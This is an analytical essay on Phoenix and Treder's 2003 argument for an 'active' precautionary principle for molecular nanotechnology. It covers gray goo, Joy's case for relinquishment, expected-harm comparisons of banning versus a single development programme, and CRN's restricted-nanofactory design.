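# Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder on the precautionary principle and nanotechnology

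## Molecular manufacturing and the calls to give it up, 1986 to 2002

In January 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a policy group that Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had founded the month before, published *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* (Treder 2003). The short paper applies the principle to molecular manufacturing, which means building products by using computers to control the placement of atoms or molecules. Treder rejected a "strict" form of the principle, which forbids risky action, and endorsed an "active" form, which calls for the least risky workable plan. He argued that giving up the technology carried its own dangers, and that the safest plan appeared to be a single development programme whose manufacturing capability people could then use widely, under restrictions.

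Phoenix and Treder assume a good deal of background knowledge in their paper, which is a few pages long. Its first readers already knew the idea of a machine that copies itself. Many had followed a public dispute over whether such a machine could exist, and had heard a famous computer scientist call for abandoning the research altogether.

### Machines that build machines

The idea goes back to a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might one day build things by arranging individual atoms. The engineer K. Eric Drexler turned the suggestion into a research programme. In a 1981 paper, he pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that strings amino acids into proteins, as a molecular machine that already builds molecules to order. He argued that engineers could make artificial machines with the same ability. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for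 general readers, he described the "assembler", a molecular machine able to build other molecular machines, and the "replicator", which builds exact copies of itself. He gave the technical treatment in *Nanosystems* (1992).

Copying matters because a single assembler would be too slow to be useful. The chemist Richard Smalley, a critic of the idea, illustrated this in *Scientific American* in September 2001. An assembler that places a billion atoms a second would need millions of years (the division gives about 19 million) to place a mole of them, which for carbon is 12 grams. If the assembler consisted of a billion atoms and copied itself first, each copy would take one second, and after a minute of doubling there would be 2^60 assemblers, roughly a billion billion. Together they would place the mole in about half a millisecond.

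The fear is that a machine that copies itself and finds its own raw material could keep doing damage until something stops it, unlike a bomb, which does its damage once. Drexler raised the danger himself in 1986, warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This hypothetical machine, a small device that feeds on living matter and copies itself without control, became known as "gray goo". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, preferred the more exact term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's living environment.

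Gray goo would need more than the ability to copy itself, though. In a later CRN text that Freitas reproduces, the group listed five capabilities that a single tiny device would have to combine: moving through the environment, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, a full set of blueprints with the computers to read them, a metabolism that turns random chemicals into feedstock, and fabrication. A fabricator inside a factory needs only the last of these and stops working when unplugged. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007) reports that Freitas estimated in April 2000 that such replicators could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week, but would more likely starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond.

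### The dispute over feasibility

Several prominent scientists thought the worry was unfounded because the machines were impossible. Treder's example is the chemist George Whitesides, who wrote in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Smalley. Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, described two problems that he called fundamental. He argued that an assembler must control every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that there is no room there for all the manipulator arms this would take (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that the atoms being moved would stick to the arm, so it could not release them in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

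Drexler, Freitas and several colleagues replied the same year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip, much as laboratories had begun to do with scanning tunneling microscopes. Stickiness would spoil some reactions but not others. The ribosome builds proteins despite both the fat and sticky finger problems, which is evidence against a fundamental barrier. They also objected to Smalley's assumed speed of a billion placements a second. *Nanosystems* assumed a million, because at a billion the machine would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. If each machine contains a billion atoms, the slower speed stretches Smalley's minute of repeated doubling to about 17 hours, but the number of machines still doubles with each generation.

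The exchange continued with two open letters from Drexler in 2003 and ended that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*. By then Smalley had come to accept that something like an enzyme or a ribosome can do precise chemistry, but he asked how such a machine, which as far as anyone knew had to work in water, could make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor solvents and would steer reactions by mechanical position alone. Smalley thought most such reactions would yield the wrong product. The exchange badly weakened Smalley's claim of a basic impossibility. Drexler answered his narrower question, about which chemistry the machines would use, in theory but not by experiment, and it was still open when the exchange ended, eleven months after CRN's paper.

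### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, and he went on to write software. In the summer of 1999 he heard that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He reread Drexler and was alarmed. Wired published Joy's essay in April 2000, and it reached far more people than the earlier warnings had.

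Joy treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had come out of government laboratories and needed rare materials, whereas companies were pursuing the new technologies for profit, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to do enormous harm. He considered two solutions and rejected both. Settling space would leave most people behind, and the same dangers might follow the settlers. A defensive shield of the kind Drexler had proposed, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up technologies too dangerous to develop, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

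He cited the abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they are hard to create but easy to copy afterwards, and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons had followed. He also recalled the Acheson-Lilienthal report of the 1940s, which proposed, without success, that nations hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency.

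Joy wanted enforcement through inspections like those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open their secrets to inspectors, presumably in exchange for new protections for intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would swear an oath like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle whatever the personal consequences. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell from legitimate work, and these technologies do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses.

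### Replies to Joy

Most of the replies from people who took molecular manufacturing seriously did not dispute the danger but objected to the proposed remedy. In June 2000 Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, made a historical argument that Freitas quotes at length. In 1875 Britain, then the leading power, worried about high explosives and barred private experiments with explosives and rocketry. Reynolds said that, as a result, German missiles fell on London rather than the reverse. He argued that bans on nanotechnology would likewise push research underground, often under secret government sponsorship, while work on diseases and environmental problems suffered. The historical argument is weak because the ban Reynolds describes applied to private experiments, which would have left the British government free to build rockets during the seventy years before the missiles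 arrived.

His second argument was better, because it addressed Joy's own precedent. In *Wait a Nano-Second…*, Reynolds and Kopel (2000) pointed out that both superpowers had given germ warfare a low priority until they agreed to ban it. Once the Americans were likely to comply, the Soviet Union stood to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and it set up a large new organisation, Biopreparat, which turned smallpox into a weapon. A ban on nanotechnology would reward cheats in the same way, and small, cheap laboratories would be hard to find.

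Joy's supporters could answer that the 1972 convention, as Hughes notes, had no means of inspection or enforcement, and that Joy had asked for inspection. The Soviet case is therefore evidence against relinquishment without verification. It is harder to say whether anyone could verify a ban on a technology with so many ordinary uses. On that question, Joy's own account of the difficulty supports his critics more than the history does.

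James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued for regulation in a 2001 paper that he later revised. He agreed with Joy that the threats were real, including those from self-replicating machines, and thought even a small chance of such a catastrophe justified action. But he argued that governments had never managed to prohibit a technology with large peaceful uses, and that a full ban would also stop research on defences. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the safety of civil nuclear power and investigates states suspected of using it as cover for weapons. Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to verify and enforce, because he did not trust industry or individual states to regulate themselves. He acknowledged that this would be difficult, since the United States and Russia had both refused "anytime, anywhere"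 inspections of their nuclear sites. Inspectors looking for illicit replicators would have much the same job under his scheme as under Joy's, but regulation would allow lawful work, including research on defences, to continue.

Others proposed narrower limits. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), a rebuttal published in October 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books had contributed to Joy's worries, called the developments inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight. In a magazine article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he accepted relinquishment "at the right level". Researchers would give up only physical machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. This was already a guideline of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for the technology. Kurzweil also mentioned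 Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, a design in which a machine carries no blueprint of itself and must get its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so copying stops if the transmission is cut. Freitas wanted an international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" built as hardware, but would still have allowed computer simulations.

A ban limited to machines that forage would hinder manufacturing little, because factories don't need them. It also wouldn't stop someone who wants to build one, so the scheme depends on detection and defence, and Joy had already criticised the defences.

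### What the ETC Group wanted to stop

A separate campaign began in 2002, and people soon confused it with Joy's. The ETC Group, a Canadian-based organisation known for opposing genetically modified crops, asked heads of state to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes and very fine metal oxide powders. Companies were already selling these materials by the ton for sunscreens, paints and catalysts. The ETC Group gave toxicological reasons in *No Small Matter!* (2002). Researchers had told the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles collect in the livers of laboratory animals and can enter living cells, and one of them wondered whether nanotubes might be "the next asbestos". These concerns were about materials with no moving parts or instructions, not machines that copy themselves.

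The ETC Group widened its demand in late January 2003, the same month as CRN's paper. Its report *The Big Down* (2003) put nanoparticles and molecular manufacture under one label, "Atomtechnologies", but assessed their risks in separate chapters. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group now called for a halt to all research and development on molecular manufacturing, in addition to the moratorium it already wanted on nanomaterials. Pat Mooney, the group's director, said the moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and government oversight, and that he cared more about an international convention for evaluating new technologies. Reynolds told the same outlet that "no one is doing it anyway" and compared the proposed halt to a moratorium on faster-than-light travel.

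The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) answered within days. In *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), Treder and Phoenix agreed with many of the group's points but insisted that governments must analyse and administer the two technologies separately. They said a shutdown of molecular work would drive it underground and could create a black market. The separation is sound, and it also means that doubts about whether assemblers can exist are no argument against testing sunscreen.

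### The precautionary principle

Much of this dispute was about who should act, and on how much evidence. Environmental lawyers already had the precautionary principle for such questions, although its wording varied. The most widely accepted version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In 1998 some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets beside the Rio one. Under the Wingspread statement, people should take precautionary measures against threats to health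 or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes an activity must prove that it is safe, rather than leaving the public to prove that it is harmful. The process of applying the principle must be open and democratic, and it must examine every alternative, "including no action".

Applegate (2002) observed in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* that the Rio text does not mention the burden of proof. For molecular manufacturing, Rio and Wingspread would have very different effects. A government could satisfy Rio by paying for safeguards early while research continued. Under Wingspread, developers would have to show the safety of a machine that nobody had yet built. Even so, Wingspread only calls for people to consider doing nothing. Applegate found no text of the principle that demands an outright ban, and he attributed that reading to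 caricature. Reynolds and Kopel give an example of such a reading when they write that the principle forbids trying anything new without certainty that it is "absolutely safe".

Paul Lin-Easton, a new law graduate of the University of Hawaii, applied the precautionary principle to molecular nanotechnology more than a year before CRN did. In *It's Time for the Environmentalists to Think Small--Real Small*, Lin-Easton (2001) drew four requirements from the principle's various texts: proponents must prove safety, someone must examine all the alternatives, governments and researchers must act before harm occurs, and the public must take part. He treated Joy's relinquishment as the "strict application" of the principle. He also argued that the principle applied even though scientists disagreed about the danger, because it was written for cases of uncertainty.

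Lin-Easton then had difficulty with the burden of proof. The technology promised to clean up existing pollution, so blocking it could prolong environmental harm, yet no one could prove that research on green products would never serve a destructive end. He thought it unlikely that any government would agree to relinquishment. He considered the Foresight guidelines sensible, but nothing in them compelled anyone to comply. He ended by calling for environmental lawyers to join the discussion, and did not settle how much assurance of safety would be enough or whether anyone could separate safe research from hazardous research.

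Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002 to work on such questions. Phoenix, a Stanford-trained computer scientist who had been writing about molecular manufacturing since 2000, directed the research, and Treder ran the organisation, an affiliate of the charity World Care, from New York. In CRN's *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003), they argued that complete relinquishment was as irresponsible as "entirely unfettered development". They believed they could show that in many areas a middle course was safer than either.

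## The January 2003 paper: two forms of precaution and the risks of inaction

CRN's founders set out their middle course in two papers that January. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) described a kind of factory they thought people could use widely without danger. The paper on precaution addressed the prior question of whether anyone who takes precaution seriously can support developing the technology at all. The copy hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists only Treder as author, while *Safe Utilization* lists both founders. The difference matters little, because Treder wrote as "we" on the group's behalf. He also called the precaution paper "a CRN research paper" in a press release that May, *CRN Analysis Of The Precautionary Principle, As Applied To MNT* (Treder 2003), where MNT stands for molecular nanotechnology.

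### The strict form

Treder notes that people use the name "precautionary principle" for at least two different ideas. One, which he calls the strict form, "requires inaction when action might pose a risk". He likens it to the maxim "First, do no harm". Applied to research, the strict form rules out any line of investigation that could lead to harm.

His first objection is that almost every action carries some risk, especially research into unsolved questions, so anyone who followed the rule strictly would have to stop nearly all science. His second is that inaction also carries risks, which may be larger than those of acting. The strict form would forbid a project with great potential to reduce one danger if it had a small potential to create another. The second objection matters more for the rest of the paper. Someone could agree that the rule is absurd for science in general and still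 apply it to a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, roughly as Joy did, but the risks of inaction would count even there.

Treder quotes two writers as evidence that people hold the strict form. A journalist writing about the regulation of nanotechnology described the principle as "limiting scientific exploration when its impact is in doubt". Treder adds that this reading is not just journalistic carelessness, and cites Mae-Wan Ho, a biologist who wanted the principle applied to genetically modified crops and wrote that "the perpetrators" must prove the technology "safe beyond reasonable doubt".

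Ho's sentence is poor evidence for his point. It sets a burden of proof, which rules out only products that fail to meet it. Ho's collaborator Peter Saunders, a mathematician at King's College London, used almost the same words. In *Use and Abuse of the Precautionary Principle*, he explained them by comparing the standard to the one in a criminal trial, where jurors have to be confident of guilt but not absolutely certain. He wrote that a demand for absolute proof would stop technology "dead in its tracks" and that he knew of nobody who was making it. He also thought that how convinced people need to be "depends on how much we need it", so he did consider what people would lose by going without. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Ho and Saunders supported a five-year moratorium on releasing new modified organisms, to give scientists time for research.

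The strict form circulated in the press. Butterflies and Wheels collected two newspaper definitions from May 2003 in *The precautionary principle*. According to the *Toronto Star*, the principle meant that "nothing should ever be done until it has been proved safe", and the *Rocky Mountain News* printed a similar definition. On 1 May the online magazine Spiked published an article in which scientists imagined what society would have lost if the principle had governed science in the past. Treder answered it with a press release the next day. He added no new argument and mostly repeated passages from the paper, but the distinction between the two forms let him reject the version that would have stopped past science and still defend precaution.

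Two categories are too few, because many real demands for precaution fit neither. Applegate describes the core of the principle as restricting activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences "until the uncertainty is largely resolved". He treats such restrictions as provisional. They imply that someone will work to reduce the uncertainty, so a ban on research would defeat their purpose. The moratorium that Ho and Saunders supported and the ETC Group's original demand for a halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials are both restrictions of this kind. Treder's objections to the strict form do not undermine either one.

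He has a point, though, because a burden of proof becomes a ban when nobody can meet it. A seed company can test a modified plant under containment before selling it, but in 2003 nobody had a nanofactory to test, and Lin-Easton had already found that no one could prove where the research would lead. Treder does not distinguish between requiring proof of safety before any research begins, which amounts to the strict form of precaution, and requiring it before use, which allows research to go on.

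### The active form

Treder's active form of precaution requires people to choose less risky alternatives when available and to take responsibility for potential risks. It does not automatically rule out dangerous activities, but people must make an appropriate effort to reduce the risk, which may mean doing something else instead.

Treder's first source is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which he calls "Article 15". He takes it to mean that if damage is likely but not certain, the lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to reduce the damage. The Rio text is broader and covers "threats" of serious damage, whether or not the damage is likely. The difference matters because he goes on to say that nobody knew whether gray goo was even possible. The Rio text also falls short of what he needs, because it removes one excuse for delay but contains no instruction to look for safer alternatives.

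That instruction comes from his second source, a handbook for activists written for the Science and Environmental Health Network, which had convened the Wingspread meeting. Tickner, Raffensperger and Myers, in *The Precautionary Principle in Action*, list five components of a precautionary approach:

1. Take action before science has established cause and effect.
2. Set goals and plan backwards from them, instead of relying on forecasts and risk calculations. Sweden, for example, set a goal of phasing out persistent and bioaccumulative substances in products by 2007.
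3. Seek out and evaluate alternatives, including giving up the activity, and examine each alternative as stringently as the activity itself.
4. Shift the burden of proof to the people who propose an activity. They should also bear financial responsibility for harm and monitor the effects.
5. Make decisions more thoroughly and democratically, and involve the people whom the activity may affect.

A 1989 Massachusetts law shows how this can work without a ban. Manufacturers that use certain quantities of about 900 industrial chemicals must study why they use them and whether a safer alternative would work, but they do not have to switch. Tickner and colleagues report that between 1990 and 1995, companies in the state cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their total use of the chemicals by 20 percent.

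Treder had quoted Ho's demand for proof of safety as an example of the strict form, but the same demand is the fourth component of his model of the active form, so the burden of proof cannot be what separates the two. Other parts of the handbook are also stricter than his summary suggests. Tickner and colleagues call bans and phase-outs the strongest precautionary action, and they advise that where a danger is unknowable, "high uncertainty about possible harm is good reason not to go ahead". They also suggest that developers post a bond to cover the worst possible consequences, which no company could do for the loss of the biosphere. A regulator who followed the whole handbook might well stop molecular manufacturing.

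Treder mainly takes the search for alternatives from the handbook, which does support him on that point. Tickner and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that precaution can push people towards something worse. In one of their examples, a town that closes a leaking landfill may have to burn its waste instead, and the incinerator's emissions are a serious problem too. Treder's objection to the strict form is much the same, except that the worse alternative in his case is doing nothing.

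### Gray goo

Treder then applies both forms to gray goo. In his description, the danger arises only if someone deliberately designs a machine that can forage. He thinks such a machine would be quite difficult to design and mostly useless, especially if everything had to fit into a system too small to recapture easily. But scientists did not know enough to say how likely the danger was, or whether it was possible in theory. Treder considers this exactly the kind of case the principle was meant for, and quotes the handbook's "litmus test" of a threat of harm combined with scientific uncertainty.

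The strict form would forbid any research that might lead to gray goo. He writes that the active form "might give a very different answer", but he never quite says what that answer would be for gray goo. An obvious candidate is the Foresight Institute's rule against foraging machines, and the case for that rule does not depend on whether the technology is inevitable.

Treder makes a broader argument, probably because gray goo was not his main worry. He regarded arms races and the widespread use of destructive products as "more pressing" dangers. Restricting one design does little to reduce those dangers, because a general-purpose factory that cannot forage could still make weapons.

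### The case against a ban

Treder's argument that giving up the technology would not work is spread over several paragraphs. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can feasibly enforce a permanent, global ban on advanced nanotechnology.
2. The underlying technologies are advancing for other, legitimate reasons. Treder expected that within a few decades at most, people in biology, electronics, materials science and medicine would commonly manipulate complex molecules in complex ways. Companies were already using rapid prototyping and automated assembly.
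3. Because of the military potential, nations will not risk letting others get there first.
4. The promised benefits will encourage development and make a ban harder to pass and to enforce.
5. A ban might therefore delay molecular manufacturing, but sooner or later someone will succeed in building it.

If this is right, abstaining does not make the world safe from the technology. Treder lists three "severe risks" of inaction. People may find no other solution to certain pressing problems. If responsible people hold back, less responsible people may develop and use the technology. And a world that does not understand the technology will be badly prepared for irresponsible use. The strict form gives these risks no weight, so he rejects it as a test of policy. The active form requires people to find the least risky plan that is "realistically feasible", which he believed was a single development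 programme.

Treder's only historical evidence about bans is nuclear weapons. He concedes that non-proliferation has been "more or less successful", but points out that many nations have gained a nuclear capability in half a century. By 2003, nearly sixty years after the first bomb, eight or nine states had nuclear weapons. This supports his case if a single breach is disastrous, but if the aim is to slow the spread, it is a considerable success. The comparison is also loose, because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons and so was not a universal ban.

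Treder could have made a better argument from Joy's earlier contrast between nuclear weapons and technologies within reach of a small group. A ban on molecular manufacturing would be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear weapons, and a breach could do more harm. But a plan for "one—and only one" programme would also require someone to stop all the others, which would raise the same enforcement problem.

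Treder's claim that a ban cannot be permanent leaves room for a temporary one, and he accepts that delay may be possible. A ten-year ban could be valuable if governments used the time to develop defences or negotiate an inspection treaty. To oppose a temporary halt, he has to argue that only responsible people would observe it and that they would fall behind in the meantime. That may well be true, but the nuclear record does not settle who would comply.

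The three risks also rest on different assumptions. The lack of other solutions would do harm even if everyone obeyed a ban. Treder mentions manufacturing with much less pollution, mechanical replacements for dangerous chemicals, medical products that could save millions of lives, and farming that uses less land and water. These benefits would be large if the technology worked, but in 2003 that was as uncertain as gray goo. The danger from less responsible developers arises only if some of them evade the ban. Ignorance is less of a worry if people can learn enough without building anything, for instance from the simulations that Freitas's moratorium would have allowed. However, people designing a defence would presumably want to test it on something real.

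### From preventing harm to building the technology

The Rio Declaration supports measures that prevent environmental damage, but Treder ends by recommending the development of a technology that might cause it. To base this recommendation on the Declaration, he needs three further premises. The first is that the threat will arise whatever responsible people do. The second is that their development programme would make irresponsible development less likely or less harmful, by enough to outweigh the new dangers it creates. The third is that no safer measure, such as defensive research or a treaty with inspections, would work as well.

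Treder argues for the first of these in some detail, but for the comparison of plans he mostly refers readers to CRN's other papers. He promises, as few policy groups do, that CRN will publicise any safer proposal that looks workable and will publicly retract its own if someone finds a fundamental flaw. Critics would still have to come up with the alternative, whereas Tickner and colleagues would give that job to the people proposing the activity.

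Whether proceeding is better than abstaining depends heavily on how much the programme lowers the chance of irresponsible development. Suppose, purely for illustration, that irresponsible development would do 50 units of harm and responsible development 20, and that the harms add up if both happen. Let p be the chance of irresponsible development if responsible people abstain, and q the chance if they proceed. Leaving benefits aside, the expected harm is 50p if they abstain and 20 + 50q if they proceed, so proceeding is better only if p − q is greater than 0.4.

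Showing that a ban would fail is not enough to justify a responsible programme, because the programme must also make irresponsible development sufficiently less likely. If p = 0.9, a ban would almost certainly fail, and abstaining has an expected loss of 45. If the programme would cut the chance of irresponsible development to q = 0.3, proceeding has an expected loss of 35 and is the better choice. If it would cut the chance only to q = 0.6, proceeding has an expected loss of 50 and is worse. Even if irresponsible development were certain without the programme (p = 1), proceeding would be better only if q were below 0.6.

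Nearly all of Treder's evidence concerns p. A responsible programme might lower q by developing the technology first and supplying others with products, so they have less reason to build their own factories. It might also raise q, because its results could leak, its staff could leave, and rivals could speed up. If responsible development also brought benefits worth 10, the required difference would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and proceeding would be better even at q = 0.6, with an expected loss of 40 rather than 45. Someone who expects large benefits therefore needs much less confidence that the programme will hold back its rivals.

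Nobody in 2003 could estimate p or q with any confidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rules for choosing without probabilities, both of which philosophers have proposed as versions of the precautionary principle. Under maximin, one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, one looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice available in the same situation, and picks the option for which that largest shortfall is smallest. With the same invented costs, again leaving benefits aside, there are four possible situations:

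| What irresponsible developers would do | Cost of abstaining | Cost of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Build only if responsible people abstain | 50 | 20 |
| Build in either case | 50 | 70 |
| Build in neither case | 0 | 20 |
| Build only if responsible people proceed | 0 | 70 |

Maximin favours abstaining, because the worst outcome is 50 if responsible people abstain and 70 if they proceed. Minimax regret supports Treder's position only if the last row can be ruled out. Without that row, abstaining could be 30 units worse than proceeding, while proceeding could be at most 20 units worse than abstaining, so the rule favours proceeding. With it, proceeding could be 70 units worse, so the rule favours abstaining. The last row describes a programme that provokes a rival which would otherwise never have started. Treder could hardly dismiss that possibility, since he counted arms races among the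 main dangers of the technology.

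## The plan: one programme and restricted nanofactories, 2003 to 2008

CRN answered the worry about rivals by arguing that once Treder's single programme had succeeded, people everywhere could have restricted factories, and few would have a reason to develop their own.

*Safe Utilization* argues for having only one programme because, after the first success, a second, independent project would be "both far easier and far more dangerous". Phoenix and Treder don't explain why. The project would probably be easier because the second team would know that the machine can work, and could hire people from the first team or use computers that the first factory had made. The danger is probably that nobody could make the second team build restrictions into its factory.

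If governments kept the technology from the public, Phoenix and Treder expected pent-up demand to create a black market that nobody could control.

Sharing restricted nanofactories should work well for people who want cheap goods, since a poor country has little reason to develop its own nanofactory if it can have a restricted one for almost nothing. It works badly for an army that wants weapons the restricted factory won't make, and Treder's case against a ban had relied on the existence of such armies. The programme would have to supply governments with weapons, or someone would have to stop them from making their own. *Safe Utilization* says only that national security will require limits on weapons, and leaves the details to later papers.

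### Reynolds's scale

Phoenix and Treder presented their scheme as an improvement on a report by Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who had replied to Joy. The report came out in November 2002, and UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002) summarised its advice as modest government regulation and open professional conduct. Reynolds then expanded the argument in a law journal article, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds 2003), which set out policies ranging from complete prohibition, through restriction to military programmes and moderate regulation, to no restriction.

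Reynolds repeated that inspectors would struggle to find small laboratories and added that a ban would have to be "both universal and perfect". If it stopped 99.999 percent of the research but missed a few projects in rogue states, those states would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack countermeasures.

He disliked military secrecy almost as much. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some information is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, and one small company that applied for a patent learned that its staff needed security clearance to keep using their own invention. He also expected secret work to produce less reliable and more dangerous machines, because fewer people would find the faults. He preferred the approach taken in biotechnology. In the 1970s, geneticists agreed to postpone certain risky experiments until they had met to write safety guidelines, which the US National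 Institutes of Health then turned into rules for the research it funded. The epidemics critics had feared did not happen, and a large industry developed.

Phoenix and Treder objected that a single scale forces a trade-off between safety and benefits. They wanted to control manufacturing capacity and products separately. A government could then be very strict about nanofactories and fairly relaxed about most of their products, since a car made in a nanofactory can't copy itself.

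This is an improvement on the scale, although Reynolds was less one-dimensional than they suggest. His article treats laboratory safety separately from limits on access, export controls and inherently safe design. His argument about perfection also applies to CRN's scheme, because it prohibits anyone outside the programme from having an unrestricted nanofactory.

### The restricted nanofactory

The design in *Safe Utilization* works as follows:

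1. Engineers fasten the fabricators, the machines that place the atoms, inside a box about the size of a microwave oven. The fabricators depend on the box for power and feed small parts onto conveyor belts. Other machinery joins these parts into larger and larger ones until the product is complete.
2. Every order goes through a single interface, which starts work only on approved designs.
3. The factory stays in contact with a central controller, which keeps the library of designs. Each design carries a cryptographic signature, a code that lets the factory check that the design really came from the library. A factory that loses its connection permanently disables itself.
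4. Each design can carry its own conditions. Only a doctor could order certain medical tools, for example, and only the inventor could make a product that was still awaiting approval.
5. Designers work with ready-made blocks 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms in all. Each block is several times smaller than a bacterium and might hold a tiny motor or a computer.
6. A restricted factory may copy itself as often as its owner likes, because the copy has the same restrictions.

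Phoenix and Treder also considered a simpler factory with a fixed list of designs. They thought it would be fairly reliable but not very useful, and that an owner might take it apart and reprogram it without anyone noticing. A factory with a permanent connection could report tampering as it happened, and the police could arrest the culprit.

The blocks are meant to let people invent things without learning how to build a nanofactory. Children could play with robotics kits, and software would check most simple designs for stored energy, strength and computing power. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate or a review like those for today's appliances and medicines. The blocks' safety depends partly on their size, but Phoenix and Treder also require that no block contain machinery for mechanochemistry, which means causing chemical reactions by mechanically positioning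 molecules. With such a block, a designer might be able to assemble a new kind of factory.

Some of the most valuable products, such as advanced medical devices, might need machinery that can manipulate chemicals. Phoenix and Treder accept that any such product would need careful control, even during design. Blocks do little to prevent weapons, since motors, computers and a sharp edge are enough to make one. The scheme relies on whoever approves the designs to stop weapons, and Phoenix and Treder concede that approval depends partly on human institutions.

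### What one unrestricted factory could do

Phoenix and Treder used the estimate in Drexler's *Nanosystems* that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour. If every copy does the same and there is enough feedstock, one factory becomes 1,024 in ten hours and more than 16 million in a day. In a July 2005 talk, published in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues 2006), Treder assumed a slower machine that copies itself once a day. One machine would then become 1,024 in ten days and 16 million in just over three weeks.

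The need for energy would slow this down. Phoenix and Treder cite a preliminary estimate of about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product in their chapter for the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). If each factory weighs a kilogram, the 512 copies in the tenth round need about 102,000 kilowatt-hours. Making them in an hour would draw roughly 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and making them in a day would draw about 4 megawatts. Someone would probably notice either power draw. But the factories could also make solar collectors, and Phoenix and Treder suggest that a factory might double itself and all its supporting equipment in as little as a few days. They call this speculation because nobody had detailed designs. At three days per doubling, one factory would still become 1,024 in a month.

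The copies matter because of what their owners could make with them. In a press release that the Foresight Institute carried as *Nanofactory design study prompts concern*, Treder said of Phoenix's design study, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might."

The controls therefore have to be extremely reliable. Suppose people own a billion restricted factories and that each year someone breaks the controls on any given factory with probability r, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − (1 − r)^1,000,000,000. To keep it below 1 percent, r has to be below about one in 100 billion. Independence is also a generous assumption, because the factories are copies of one another and a method that breaks the controls on one may work on all of them.

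Phoenix and Treder knew that a single breach would be enough, since anyone who got around the restrictions could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. Yet they conclude that the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", because smart cards and digital phones already used the necessary cryptography and digital rights management soon would. This is weak evidence, because cryptography can show that a message is genuine, but an attacker with a nanofactory at home can tamper with the hardware that checks the message. Programmers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999. Remote shutdown helps if the controller learns of a flaw before an attacker uses it, but it can't stop a factory that no longer responds to the controller's commands.

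Good locks might still delay a breach for years, which could be valuable if people used the time to prepare defences. But the plan can't depend on them alone, and they have no effect on a laboratory that builds its own factory from scratch.

Phoenix and Drexler addressed accidental gray goo in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004. Drexler had based his 1986 warning on an older idea of how the manufacturing would work, and he and Phoenix now argued that factories made foraging machines unnecessary. They wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator, but they considered weapons the greater problem. Their argument removed one objection to nanofactories but did not settle who would control them.

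### One programme without a monopoly

Someone would have to run the programme and keep the library. In October 2003, CRN proposed a special administrative system in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*. Treder said that the world did not need the system yet, but that it would take time to create. In the version on the Foresight Institute's site, he said that creating it at the international level could take as long as twenty years, and that the technology might arrive sooner.

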